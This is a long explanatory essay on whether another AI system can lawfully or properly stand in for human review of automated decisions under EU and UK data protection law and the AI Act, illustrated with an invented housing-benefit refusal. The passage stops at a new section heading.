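# Must a Human Review AI Decisions, or Can Another AI System Do It?

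## What it means to check an AI decision, and who could do it

Automated decision-making uses computer systems to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a public office pays them a benefit. Some of these systems apply fixed rules, while others use artificial intelligence (AI), which draws its conclusions from patterns in data. The systems make mistakes that can leave someone without a home or a job, so many legislators require that a person be able to step in. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and 12 of those explicitly give the affected person a right to human review.

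For a long time, only a person could check an AI decision. Language models can now read a claimant's file, compare it with the reasons for a refusal and flag any inconsistencies. An organisation could therefore give the check to another AI system, or run the first one again. Whether it may or should do so depends a good deal on what the check is for.

### A refusal of housing benefit

Take an invented case. A tenant whose working hours change from week to week claims housing benefit from her local council. The council's AI system processes the claim form, the payslips and three months of bank statements, calculates an income above the limit, and refuses. The refusal is wrong, because the system counted a loan from her brother as earnings. The council has three candidates for checking it:

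- (a) the same system, run again on the same file;
- (b) a different AI system, from another supplier, which receives the file and the refusal;
- (c) a caseworker, who receives the file and the refusal and can telephone the tenant.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists as a flawed assumption the expectation that automated systems will refer doubtful cases to a human, since they often cannot assess the limits of their own competence. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that would ideally alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income and, if necessary, hand over the case. In the tenant's case, the system detects no conflict at all, so the refusal stands unless a separate check stops it.

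### Decider, checker and the words for human review

The *decider* is the AI system whose output needs checking, whether that output is a final decision or only a recommendation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, notes in *What is ADM?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) that AI can play many parts in a decision, from decision support to triage. If the council's system only recommended refusal and an official signed the letter, the system would still be the decider. When people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias, the process is in effect automated, so the definition covers recommendations too.

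The *checker* is whoever or whatever examines the decider's output and can confirm it, stop it or send it back. The power to stop it is essential. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that could look and comment, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so it was not a checker in this sense.

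The decision to refuse the tenant is also a *significant decision*, meaning one with legal effects on a person or effects of similar weight. Data protection law uses this threshold, and the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), places both housing support and benefit entitlement above it. A video service's suggestion of what to watch next usually falls below it. The ICO also excludes cases where a machine only applies a simple rule that a human has already fixed, such as a business's list of the payment cards it accepts. The council's computer had to classify the payments in a bank account, and the error lies in that classification. If it had only compared one declared figure with a legal limit, one could argue that it had decided nothing.

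The terms for human review are easier to confuse. *Human intervention* is a person's re-examination of an automated decision, with power to change it. European and British data protection law lets the affected person demand it as a safeguard. *Meaningful human involvement* comes earlier, when someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome takes part in the decision itself. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, tells organisations not to confuse the two: involvement helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, while intervention is a remedy for significant decisions that do. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London local government, makes the same distinction and adds that human review must be more than a token gesture.

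*Human oversight* is supervision of a running AI system by people who can understand it, override it or stop it, but who need not take part in each decision. Definitions differ in their details. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require at least one "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

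All these definitions require a human, so an AI system cannot by definition provide human oversight, however good it becomes at finding wrong refusals. Whether a machine could do the work that people want from oversight is a separate question. According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer has the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A council could give system (b) the power to halt a letter as easily as it could give a caseworker that power, and perhaps the relevant knowledge too. It is much less clear what self-control and fitting intentions would be in a machine. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so anyone who accepts their account and doubts that software can bear responsibility will doubt that software can fully replace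 the overseer.

### Before, during and after

The council can place its check at three different points, and each exposes different mistakes.

It can check the refusal *before it takes effect*, while the letter is still unsent. The EDPS considers this the critical period, because an operator can still prevent the harm. The ICO accepts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system does not count, and neither does ad hoc spot-checking, because it leaves some decisions unchecked. At this point the checker has the tenant's file open, and an attentive one would ask about the large payment from someone with her surname.

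It can check *while supervising the running system*, which widens its attention from one refusal to the system that produces refusals. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for trends over days or weeks and may lead to retraining or redesign, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Suppose the council's system refuses people with irregular pay far more often than people on a fixed salary with the same yearly income. No single file shows this, so a caseworker who reviews files one at a time may never notice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes three measures: auditing a sample of the decision logs (10% is the example given), planting artificial anomalies to keep operators alert, and giving operators authority to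 halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. However, a supervisor can repair the system and still leave the tenant without her money.

The check can also come *afterwards, at the tenant's request*. Human intervention under data protection law is a check of this kind. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider both the data that the system used and whatever the person adds, and says that spot checks cannot meet this duty because the affected person does not trigger them. *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025) lists internal review, appeal to a tribunal, complaint to an ombudsman and judicial review as further routes in British administrative law. One advantage of a late check is that the tenant can explain that the money was a loan, which the file may not show. But she may already be behind with the rent by then, and a claimant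 who does not understand the letter, or gives up, never triggers the check.

People can also control a system before it produces anything. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose this for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions that nobody could approve one by one. A responsible person sets rules, constraints and conditions for escalation in advance, inspects the results, and revises the rules for the next round. The council might instruct its system never to refuse a claim when the result depends on a single unexplained payment, and to pass such claims to a caseworker. This rule would govern how the system decides and which claims later reach a checker. It would have saved the tenant, but it is not a check on her refusal, because it is set before there is a refusal to examine.

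### A necessary link, or the power to step in

Timing alone does not establish whether the decision can go ahead without the caseworker. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement on this basis. It is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the human's contribution. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, change or override them from outside it. They compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch, and use the distinction to define "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" more precisely.

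The council could adopt either arrangement with the same caseworker, screen and files. In the first, each refusal letter waits until the caseworker presses "approve". In the second, letters go out at midnight unless she stops them. The two are neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation from 2000, but if she is ill, no letters go out under the first and all of them go out under the second.

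Constitutive involvement can exist without any correction. Suppose the caseworker has 300 refusals a day to approve and approves every one without opening the file. No refusal can go out without her approval, so she is a necessary part of each decision, but the tenant's refusal still goes out with the loan counted as earnings. Baum and Laux do not regard such a person as an overseer. Correction can also come from someone who is not constitutively involved. Under the midnight arrangement, a supervisor who takes no part in ordinary decisions may notice the odd payment, recognise it as a loan and stop the letter, even though the refusal could have gone out without her.

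Baum and Laux conclude from cases like these that a well-run arrangement for correcting errors may protect people better than a formal requirement that a human take part. Their argument is conceptual. It shows that having a human in the chain guarantees nothing, but only experiments and case records can show how often real supervisors notice the odd payment. They add a complication for small offices, where one person often has to fill both positions. Someone who runs a process every day may know it too well to see what is wrong with it.

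A review at the tenant's request fits this scheme less well. The delayed correction that Baum and Laux describe is meant to change the system's future behaviour, whereas the tenant wants one past decision reopened. It is probably simplest to treat her request as the start of a new decision process, in which the caseworker is a necessary link.

Baum and Laux define both positions for humans, but the causal test does not require the checker to be human. The council could automatically hold its letters until system (b) gives confirmation, which would make (b) a gate, or it could let (b) scan the outgoing post and hold back suspicious refusals, which would make it a switch. The distinction therefore describes what a checker can do to a decision and doesn't settle whether the checker has to be a person.

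### What the law accepts, and what it should accept

That further matter involves two questions that people often treat as one. The first is the legal question of whether a court or regulator would accept (a) or (b) as the check that the rules require. The wording of statutes and guidance provides some strong hints. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum's *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints in part, refers to "natural persons" who can disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output.

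The other, normative question is whether a council *should* be allowed to rely on (a) or (b). The wording of a statute is weak evidence here, since legislators can be mistaken and can change their minds. Article 22D of the UK's data protection regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) as Parliament has since amended it, even lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation cases that do, or do not, involve meaningful human involvement. Such a change could alter what the council has to do without affecting how likely anyone is to spot the loan or what the tenant can reasonably expect.

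The two answers can differ in either direction. A statute might require a caseworker where system (b) would catch more wrong refusals, or permit (b) where claimants have good reason to want a person. Someone who argues that a human must check because the law requires one has therefore answered only the legal question. Nor is an AI check lawful just because it finds more errors.

Another possible answer to the normative question is not to use the AI system at all. The Dutch data protection authority, in its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns that focusing on the quality of human intervention can hide a larger problem: the decision itself may be unethical, or using an algorithm for it may be morally problematic. It also suggests that the more a decision relies on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable it may be for an algorithm alone. The EDPS says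 that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results, the organisation should keep it out of service until it has dealt with the risks. If the council's system regularly mistakes loans for wages, it may be sensible to withdraw it, whoever checks its decisions.

### Catching errors and giving a hearing

What the council should want from a checker depends on the checker's job. The obvious job is to catch errors. Gaube and colleagues say success at this depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The council can test a checker by giving it a thousand refusals whose correct outcomes are known, then measuring the share of wrong refusals it lets through (its miss rate) and the share of correct ones it flags by mistake (its false alarm rate). All three of the council's candidates can take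 this test, and the scoring does not favour a human in advance.

The other job is to give the tenant a human hearing. British law entitles her to make representations about a significant decision that was fully automated, which the ICO explains as a chance to put her point of view and supply information the organisation missed. In her case the two jobs overlap, because her explanation of the loan is also the best evidence of the error. But if the payment really was wages and the refusal was correct, a checker whose only job is to catch errors should confirm the refusal and close the file. The tenant may still want to tell someone that the rent is due on Friday, and to have a person listen and answer to her for the outcome. Counting errors cannot settle whether the council owes her that, or whether a machine could provide it.

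## Human intervention in European and British data protection law

Data protection law gives some people in the tenant's position a right to have a human review an automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. A 1995 European directive turned this into a general right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps that right in the EU. The United Kingdom had its own copy of Article 22 until February 2026, when it was replaced by rules that allow more automation. Both sets of rules use the term "human intervention", and whether an AI checker could provide it depends on how the provisions interact.

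### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of housing benefit is clearly a decision about a person with such effects, so the tenant's protection depends on whether it was based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

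The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, anticipated this in guidelines last revised in February 2018. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) reprints the main passage in its guide *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, a decision is "solely" automated when no human takes part in the decision process. But an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

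The Working Party also gives an example of a decision that does not rest solely on automated processing. A system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. The tenant's caseworker would be in this position if she read the bank statements, but probably not if she only compared the name on the letter with the name on the file.

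An older dispute is whether people must object before the article protects them. Its first paragraph gives them a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that they must. The Working Party read it as a prohibition that binds the organisation even if nobody complains. That reading helps the claimant who does not understand the letter and gives up.

The Dutch data protection authority applied the stricter reading to Uber in 2026. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated some when the poor reviews continued. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned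 events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, so neither the fine nor the authority's reasoning is final. Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in such decisions. Under the Working Party's guidelines, that change helps Uber only if those people can and do alter outcomes.

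### Three exceptions, two of which carry the right

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- (a) the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- (b) EU or national law authorises it;
- (c) the person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, which can be used in automated decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

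The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) may therefore not reach every benefit claimant directly. If the tenant lived in an EU country, her claim would rest on a statute, not a contract, and her consent would mean little if refusing it left her without money for the rent. She would probably have to look for a right to a human reviewer in the national law that authorised the automation. If an online bank automates a loan refusal on the grounds that the contract requires a fast answer, the applicant has a clearer claim to human review under Article 22(3).

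Either of them needs to know what happened before she can contest the decision. Other articles of the GDPR require "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the organisation must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that these are a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court instead of simply refusing to answer. If one AI system checked another's decision, the organisation would presumably have to explain both systems, since the tenant could not learn from "the refusal passed a check" how either one treated her brother's loan.

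### What the Spanish authority looks for in a reviewer

The AEPD expands the Working Party's brief phrase "authority and competence" into a method for assessing a person's part in a decision. The first step is to check whether the person has the formal power to alter the outcome. In the AEPD's example, an algorithm predicts whether a prisoner who applies for parole will reoffend, and a judge makes the decision. The prison officer who carries it out can change neither the prediction nor the decision, and so has no part in making it.

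The reviewer also needs the right preparation. Disputing an automated diagnosis, for example, requires a health professional in the relevant specialty who also understands the system's capabilities and limits. The AEPD warns that even a well-qualified reviewer may not be free to disagree. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, cap the number of decisions they can dispute, or penalise those who dispute them. Reviewers may also defer to the machine without any pressure. The AEPD therefore wants continuous review of the process, including the reviewers' diligence, and in some cases more than one supervisor.

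Finally, the reviewer must have a procedure that lets them step in before the decision takes effect, information about the case and the system, suitable software, and enough time. The AEPD calculates that someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, which is impossible whatever formal authority they have.

An AI checker would do well on some of these points. It can read 10,000 pages in a day, it doesn't fear for its job, and the council could give it power to stop a letter. It might do badly on others, such as identifying which facts are missing from the file, and a system from the same supplier could make the same mistakes as the one that made the decision. The AEPD uses these criteria to find out whether a person's participation is real. Someone might argue that the law should apply them to any checker,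 human or not, but a machine that met all of them would still leave the process without a person whose participation could be assessed.

### A second automated step

Suppose the council sends every refusal to system (b), the AI system from another supplier, before the letter goes out. On the Working Party's reading, the decision is still solely automated, because "solely" means that no human takes part in the process. This holds even if (b) is independent of the first system or catches nine wrong refusals in ten. If Uber had used a second fraud model to confirm the findings of the first, the Dutch authority would presumably have reached the same conclusion.

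Article 22 doesn't stop an organisation from running as many automated checks as it likes, but the second check cannot take the decision outside the article. The council would still need one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it.

The council might use a mixed arrangement, in which (b) passes the refusals that look sound and sends only the doubtful ones to a caseworker. Article 22 concerns a decision about a particular person, so the tenant's protection depends on what happened to her own refusal. A human has taken part if (b) flags the unexplained payment and the caseworker examines it properly, but not if (b) passes the refusal, even if a caseworker dealt with other people's claims. The ICO's objection to ad hoc spot checks suggests a similar conclusion in Britain.

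A caseworker who sees every refusal together with the verdict of (b) can take the decision outside Article 22 if she weighs the case herself and sometimes disagrees with both systems. If she signs whenever (b) confirms the refusal, the decision stays within Article 22 because she has no actual influence on it, like the employee the Working Party described.

### Could an AI provide the "human intervention"?

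Article 22(3) explicitly gives the person a right to obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible for the decision. Review by another AI system would not satisfy that right, even though it might produce a better answer.

The best argument for a looser reading is that requiring a human reviewer defeats the purpose of the right if that purpose is to correct mistakes and an AI reviewer would correct more of them than a hurried official. However, the article lists the right to contest the decision separately, and that right alone could cover the correction of mistakes. Human intervention must add something to it, or the legislators had no reason to include both. Rijo describes the rule's purpose as keeping a human answerable for outcomes that change lives, and if that is even part of the purpose, a more accurate machine does not fulfil it.

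The looser reading also has a structural problem. Suppose the borrower whom the online bank refused asks for human intervention, and the bank hands her request to a second AI system, which upholds the refusal. That answer is arguably a new decision that significantly affects her, and it is again based solely on automated processing. She could then demand human intervention against the second answer, then against a third, and so on until a person took the case.

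None of this prevents the human reviewer from using AI. A reviewer could ask a language model to find every payment that the first system classified as income and list the evidence for each classification. This might well improve the review. The legal risk begins when the reviewer routinely adopts the model's conclusion, because the human intervention is then only nominal.

### SCHUFA and the checker's "pass"

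Organisations can also divide a decision between them, and each can then say that the other makes it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplies scores that banks and other businesses use when they decide whether to deal with someone. Such a bureau could say that it only calculates a number and that the bank makes the decision. The Court of Justice ruled out this defence in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In the AEPD's summary, one organisation automatically generates a value from personal data and sends it to another, which bases its decision decisively on that value.

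An AI checker's "pass" could fit this description. Suppose an outside company sells verification to local authorities, runs its own AI on each file, and is responsible for its own data processing. A council official signs every refusal that has a pass and reopens every refusal that lacks one. The company has then generated a value from the tenant's data, and whether the council sends the refusal depends on that value. If the SCHUFA reasoning extends this far, the company needs its own exception under Article 22(2) and its own safeguards, which for a decision based on contract or consent include a human who can intervene. Having an official at the council would not satisfy these requirements for the company.

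The argument is weaker if the supplier only runs the software on the council's behalf, because the pass is then an internal step in the council's own decision, and Article 22 already covers that whole decision. It also matters whether the checker is a gate or a switch, in Baum and Laux's terms. If no letter can leave without a pass, the council clearly draws strongly on the pass. If letters leave at midnight unless (b) stops them, a pass is only the absence of an objection, and the council is relying mainly on the first system. A later court might also consider it important that a pass confirms a provisional decision, whereas the credit score in the Court's case came before the lender's decision.

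A checker's "stop" can raise the same issue. Stopping a refusal helps the tenant, but if (b) also checks approvals and holds back payments it flags as suspicious, she goes without money while she waits. In a different setting, the ICO treats an automatic freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud as a decision that can be significant. A council that introduces an AI checker to catch errors could therefore add a second automated decision that needs its own safeguards.

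### The British rules since February 2026

In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

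Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new wording brings much of the Working Party's guidelines into the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. As under the GDPR, adding system (b) does not stop a decision from being solely automated, because the system's involvement may be meaningful but is not human.

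Article 22B still restricts fully automated decisions based on sensitive data. If the refusal depended even partly on information about the tenant's health, for example, the council could fully automate it in only two cases. The first is that the decision rests entirely on data whose use she has explicitly consented to. The second is that a contract makes the decision necessary, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case a substantial public interest condition also applies. British law now permits full automation of most other significant decisions, provided that the organisation has a proper legal basis for using the data.

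Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are broader than the EU's in one respect, because they cover every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data, including those authorised by statute. The British tenant can therefore demand a human reviewer under Article 22C, whereas a tenant in the EU might have to look for that right in national benefits legislation. British law gives the council more freedom to automate its refusal, but a review by a machine would still not satisfy her request.

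The same section of the Act sets different rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. The police and other law enforcement authorities may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services face a much weaker test, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for "a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity must belong to a human, but apparently nobody has to use it, so a decision would fall outside the rule even if the official who could have stopped the midnight letters never looked at them.

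### Could a minister count an AI check as human involvement?

Article 22D(1) lets the Secretary of State specify cases of meaningful human involvement. Lawyers call this a deeming power, because it allows the law to treat a case as meeting the standard whether or not it otherwise would. Could a minister use it to declare that a check by an independent AI system counts as meaningful human involvement?

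Read literally, the power might extend that far. The paragraph sets no express limit on the cases that regulations may describe and does not say that those cases must include a human. Parliament would have to approve the regulations under the affirmative resolution procedure, but this is a political check that does not narrow the wording. The government's legislation website lists no Explanatory Notes for section 80, so the text has no accompanying official commentary to show which cases the drafters had in mind.

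The narrower reading is still the better one. Article 22A separates decisions with meaningful human involvement from those without it, and the power exists for the purposes of that test. The power makes sense as a way to settle doubtful cases, such as whether an official who approves fifty near-identical refusals together is sufficiently involved in each. A regulation that treated software as human involvement would abolish the distinction for the cases it covered, and a court would have good grounds to hold that Parliament had not authorised this.

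A subtler regulation would be harder to challenge. It might describe cases in which an AI system checks every decision and a trained official supervises that system, seeing only the decisions it flags. Because this arrangement involves a person, a minister could argue that the regulation only clarifies how much that person has to do. If the AI checker did not flag the decision to refuse the tenant, the law would then no longer treat that decision as solely automated, even though no human had seen her file.

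She would also lose the safeguards in Article 22C, which apply only to solely automated decisions. Under Article 22D(3), a minister can add to those safeguards, set further requirements for them, or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but cannot amend Article 22C. The paragraph contains no power to specify that a measure does satisfy them, so a minister cannot use it to declare that an AI review is human intervention. However, a regulation under Article 22D(1) could remove a class of decisions from the scope of Article 22C without amending it, and the people in that class could then not use the right to human intervention.

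The equivalent power for law enforcement also covers human involvement in reconsidering a decision, not only in making it, so a minister could also influence what counts as human review.

### What the ICO expects of reviewers

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 requires a human, not another AI system, to review the decision. The organisation should choose someone suitably qualified, train them in the system's capabilities and limits, and give them access to all the data and original facts that the system used. It should also record how they carried out the review. The organisation must act on a request within one month, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex or the person has made several.

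The ICO also says that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, there may be a problem with the system itself. In the tenant's case, a caseworker who reverses a fifth refusal over a family loan should report a possible fault in the system as well as pay the five claimants.

Several of the ICO's examples show when a person's role in a mostly automated process counts as meaningful involvement. An HR manager who reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and decides whether to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved, but a person who only types in the data is not. If a bank sets credit limits automatically and a person reviews a limit only after the customer complains, the original decision is still solely automated, because the later review cannot change how it was made.

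The ICO also warns organisations to identify the actual decision first, since otherwise they may look for human involvement at the wrong point. In its hospital example, an algorithm sorts incoming patients by urgency. This triage is itself automated decision-making if no human takes a meaningful part in it, even though doctors will see the patients later. Similarly, if an AI checker determines which claimants a caseworker hears from and which wait for months, that sorting may be a significant decision.

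Organisations seem to misjudge these points often. On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published a report on recruitment based on its contact with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the report's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. These employers had fewer safeguards than the law requires and did not realise that the rules applied to them. This sample cannot establish how common the problem is across the economy, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. If employers overestimate what their recruiters contribute, some will probably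 also overestimate what an AI checker contributes and assume that any second opinion takes them outside the rules.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation, keeps the previous version available until the new one is ready, and says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the code was also still to come that month, and that the ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents to help shape it. The details of what a reviewer must do could therefore change, but the ICO cannot use guidance to remove the requirement that the reviewer be human, because that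 requirement comes from Article 22C.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may amend its own version of Article 22. The European Commission included the article in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Rijo reports that the Commission tried to move away from reading the article as a prohibition. Governments in the Council of the EU, which has to agree the law with the European Parliament, seem to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found in March that an early compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi had campaigned against those changes and welcomed their removal, and its assessment covers only that early draft.

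The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary of GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers pseudonymised data, scientific research and breach notification, among other subjects, but not Article 22. This is consistent with EDRi's account, but a summary can omit things, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the Parliament will begin once MEPs have agreed their own position.

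The present Article 22 continues to apply until the two institutions adopt an amendment. Even an amendment that made automation easier would not by itself make an AI review count as human intervention. Britain, for example, relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions in 2026 but kept the right to a human reviewer.

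## Laws that say a human being must decide or verify

Article 22 of the GDPR covers nearly every kind of automated decision, but a human often reviews the decision only after someone complains. Several newer laws each cover one type of system or decision and require human involvement from the start. What an AI checker may do under these laws depends on the human's role. The checker can only help prepare a decision that a human must make, but it can do most of the work on individual cases if the human only has to supervise the system.

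### The AI Act: people who supervise the system

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems classed as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The tenant's council is British, so the Act doesn't cover it, but the same software would probably be classed as high-risk if a council in an EU country used it.

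Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). The provider must design the system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, reverse any particular output, and stop the whole system safely. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

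System (b) therefore cannot be the overseer. But neither article requires the overseers to look at each decision. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to decide how their staff carry out the measures the provider has indicated. A council could fairly claim to comply if system (b) examined every refusal while two caseworkers monitored the pattern of results and had the power to override any of them. The tenant might then receive a refusal that no human had read. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would still apply to that refusal, since the AI Act doesn't replace them.

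A council would probably fail if it went further and argued that an excellent AI checker leaves so little risk that the commensurate amount of human oversight is none. Article 14(2) gives the argument some support, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. But the duties to make human oversight possible (Article 14(1)) and to assign people to it (Article 26(2)) have no exception for low remaining risk. The level of risk affects how much those people have to do.

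In practice, the supplier may have more influence than the council over how human oversight works. Article 14(3) lets the supplier, as provider, build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the council, as deployer, to carry out. Article 26(1) requires the council to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require a caseworker to confirm every refusal, the council has to arrange that. If they describe an automatic alarm for unexplained payments and a supervisor who responds to it, an AI check becomes part of the human oversight, although a person still responds to it.

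System (b) might also need its own human supervisors. If its purpose is to judge whether claimants are eligible, it does the same kind of work as the first system and is probably high-risk too. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk of harm. A supplier that considers its system exempt must document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities should be able to ask for it, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law and help courts interpret it.) A tool that can release or stop refusals of housing benefit does not seem an obvious candidate for this exemption.

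### Two people for a biometric match

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium's cameras match a spectator's face to one on a list of banned supporters. A steward and a supervisor must each confirm the match before anyone turns her away, so both are gates in Baum and Laux's sense. The stadium could run a second face-recognition system and discard every match on which the two systems disagree. Stewards might then check fewer innocent spectators, but a steward and a supervisor would still have to verify every match the stadium wanted to act on. The stadium could also use another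 AI system to look for banned supporters the software missed, because a miss produces no match to verify.

Recital 73, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Two colleagues looking at the same pair of photographs could therefore comply, provided each actually verifies the match.

The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not apply there if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though the ordinary duty of human oversight remains. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a removal from the country, so the exception may drop the second person's check where it would matter most.

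Article 26(10) adds a rule for police who identify people from recordings after the event. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of "such post-remote biometric identification systems", so two face-recognition programs that agree would clearly not be enough. But the rule doesn't mention a human, and a match supported by a different kind of program, such as one that analyses phone locations, would arguably satisfy its wording. The police would still need human overseers under Article 26(2), and the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement also restricts solely automated decisions.

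### The postponement of the AI Act's duties

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amendment kept the requirement in Article 26(2) to assign oversight to natural persons, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

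Older systems have longer to comply, and some may never have to. The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A council in an EU country that installed its benefits software in 2026 and never altered it would have until that date to appoint an overseer under the Act, while a bank that scored loan applicants with an equally old and unaltered system might never have to.

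### Suspending a worker's account

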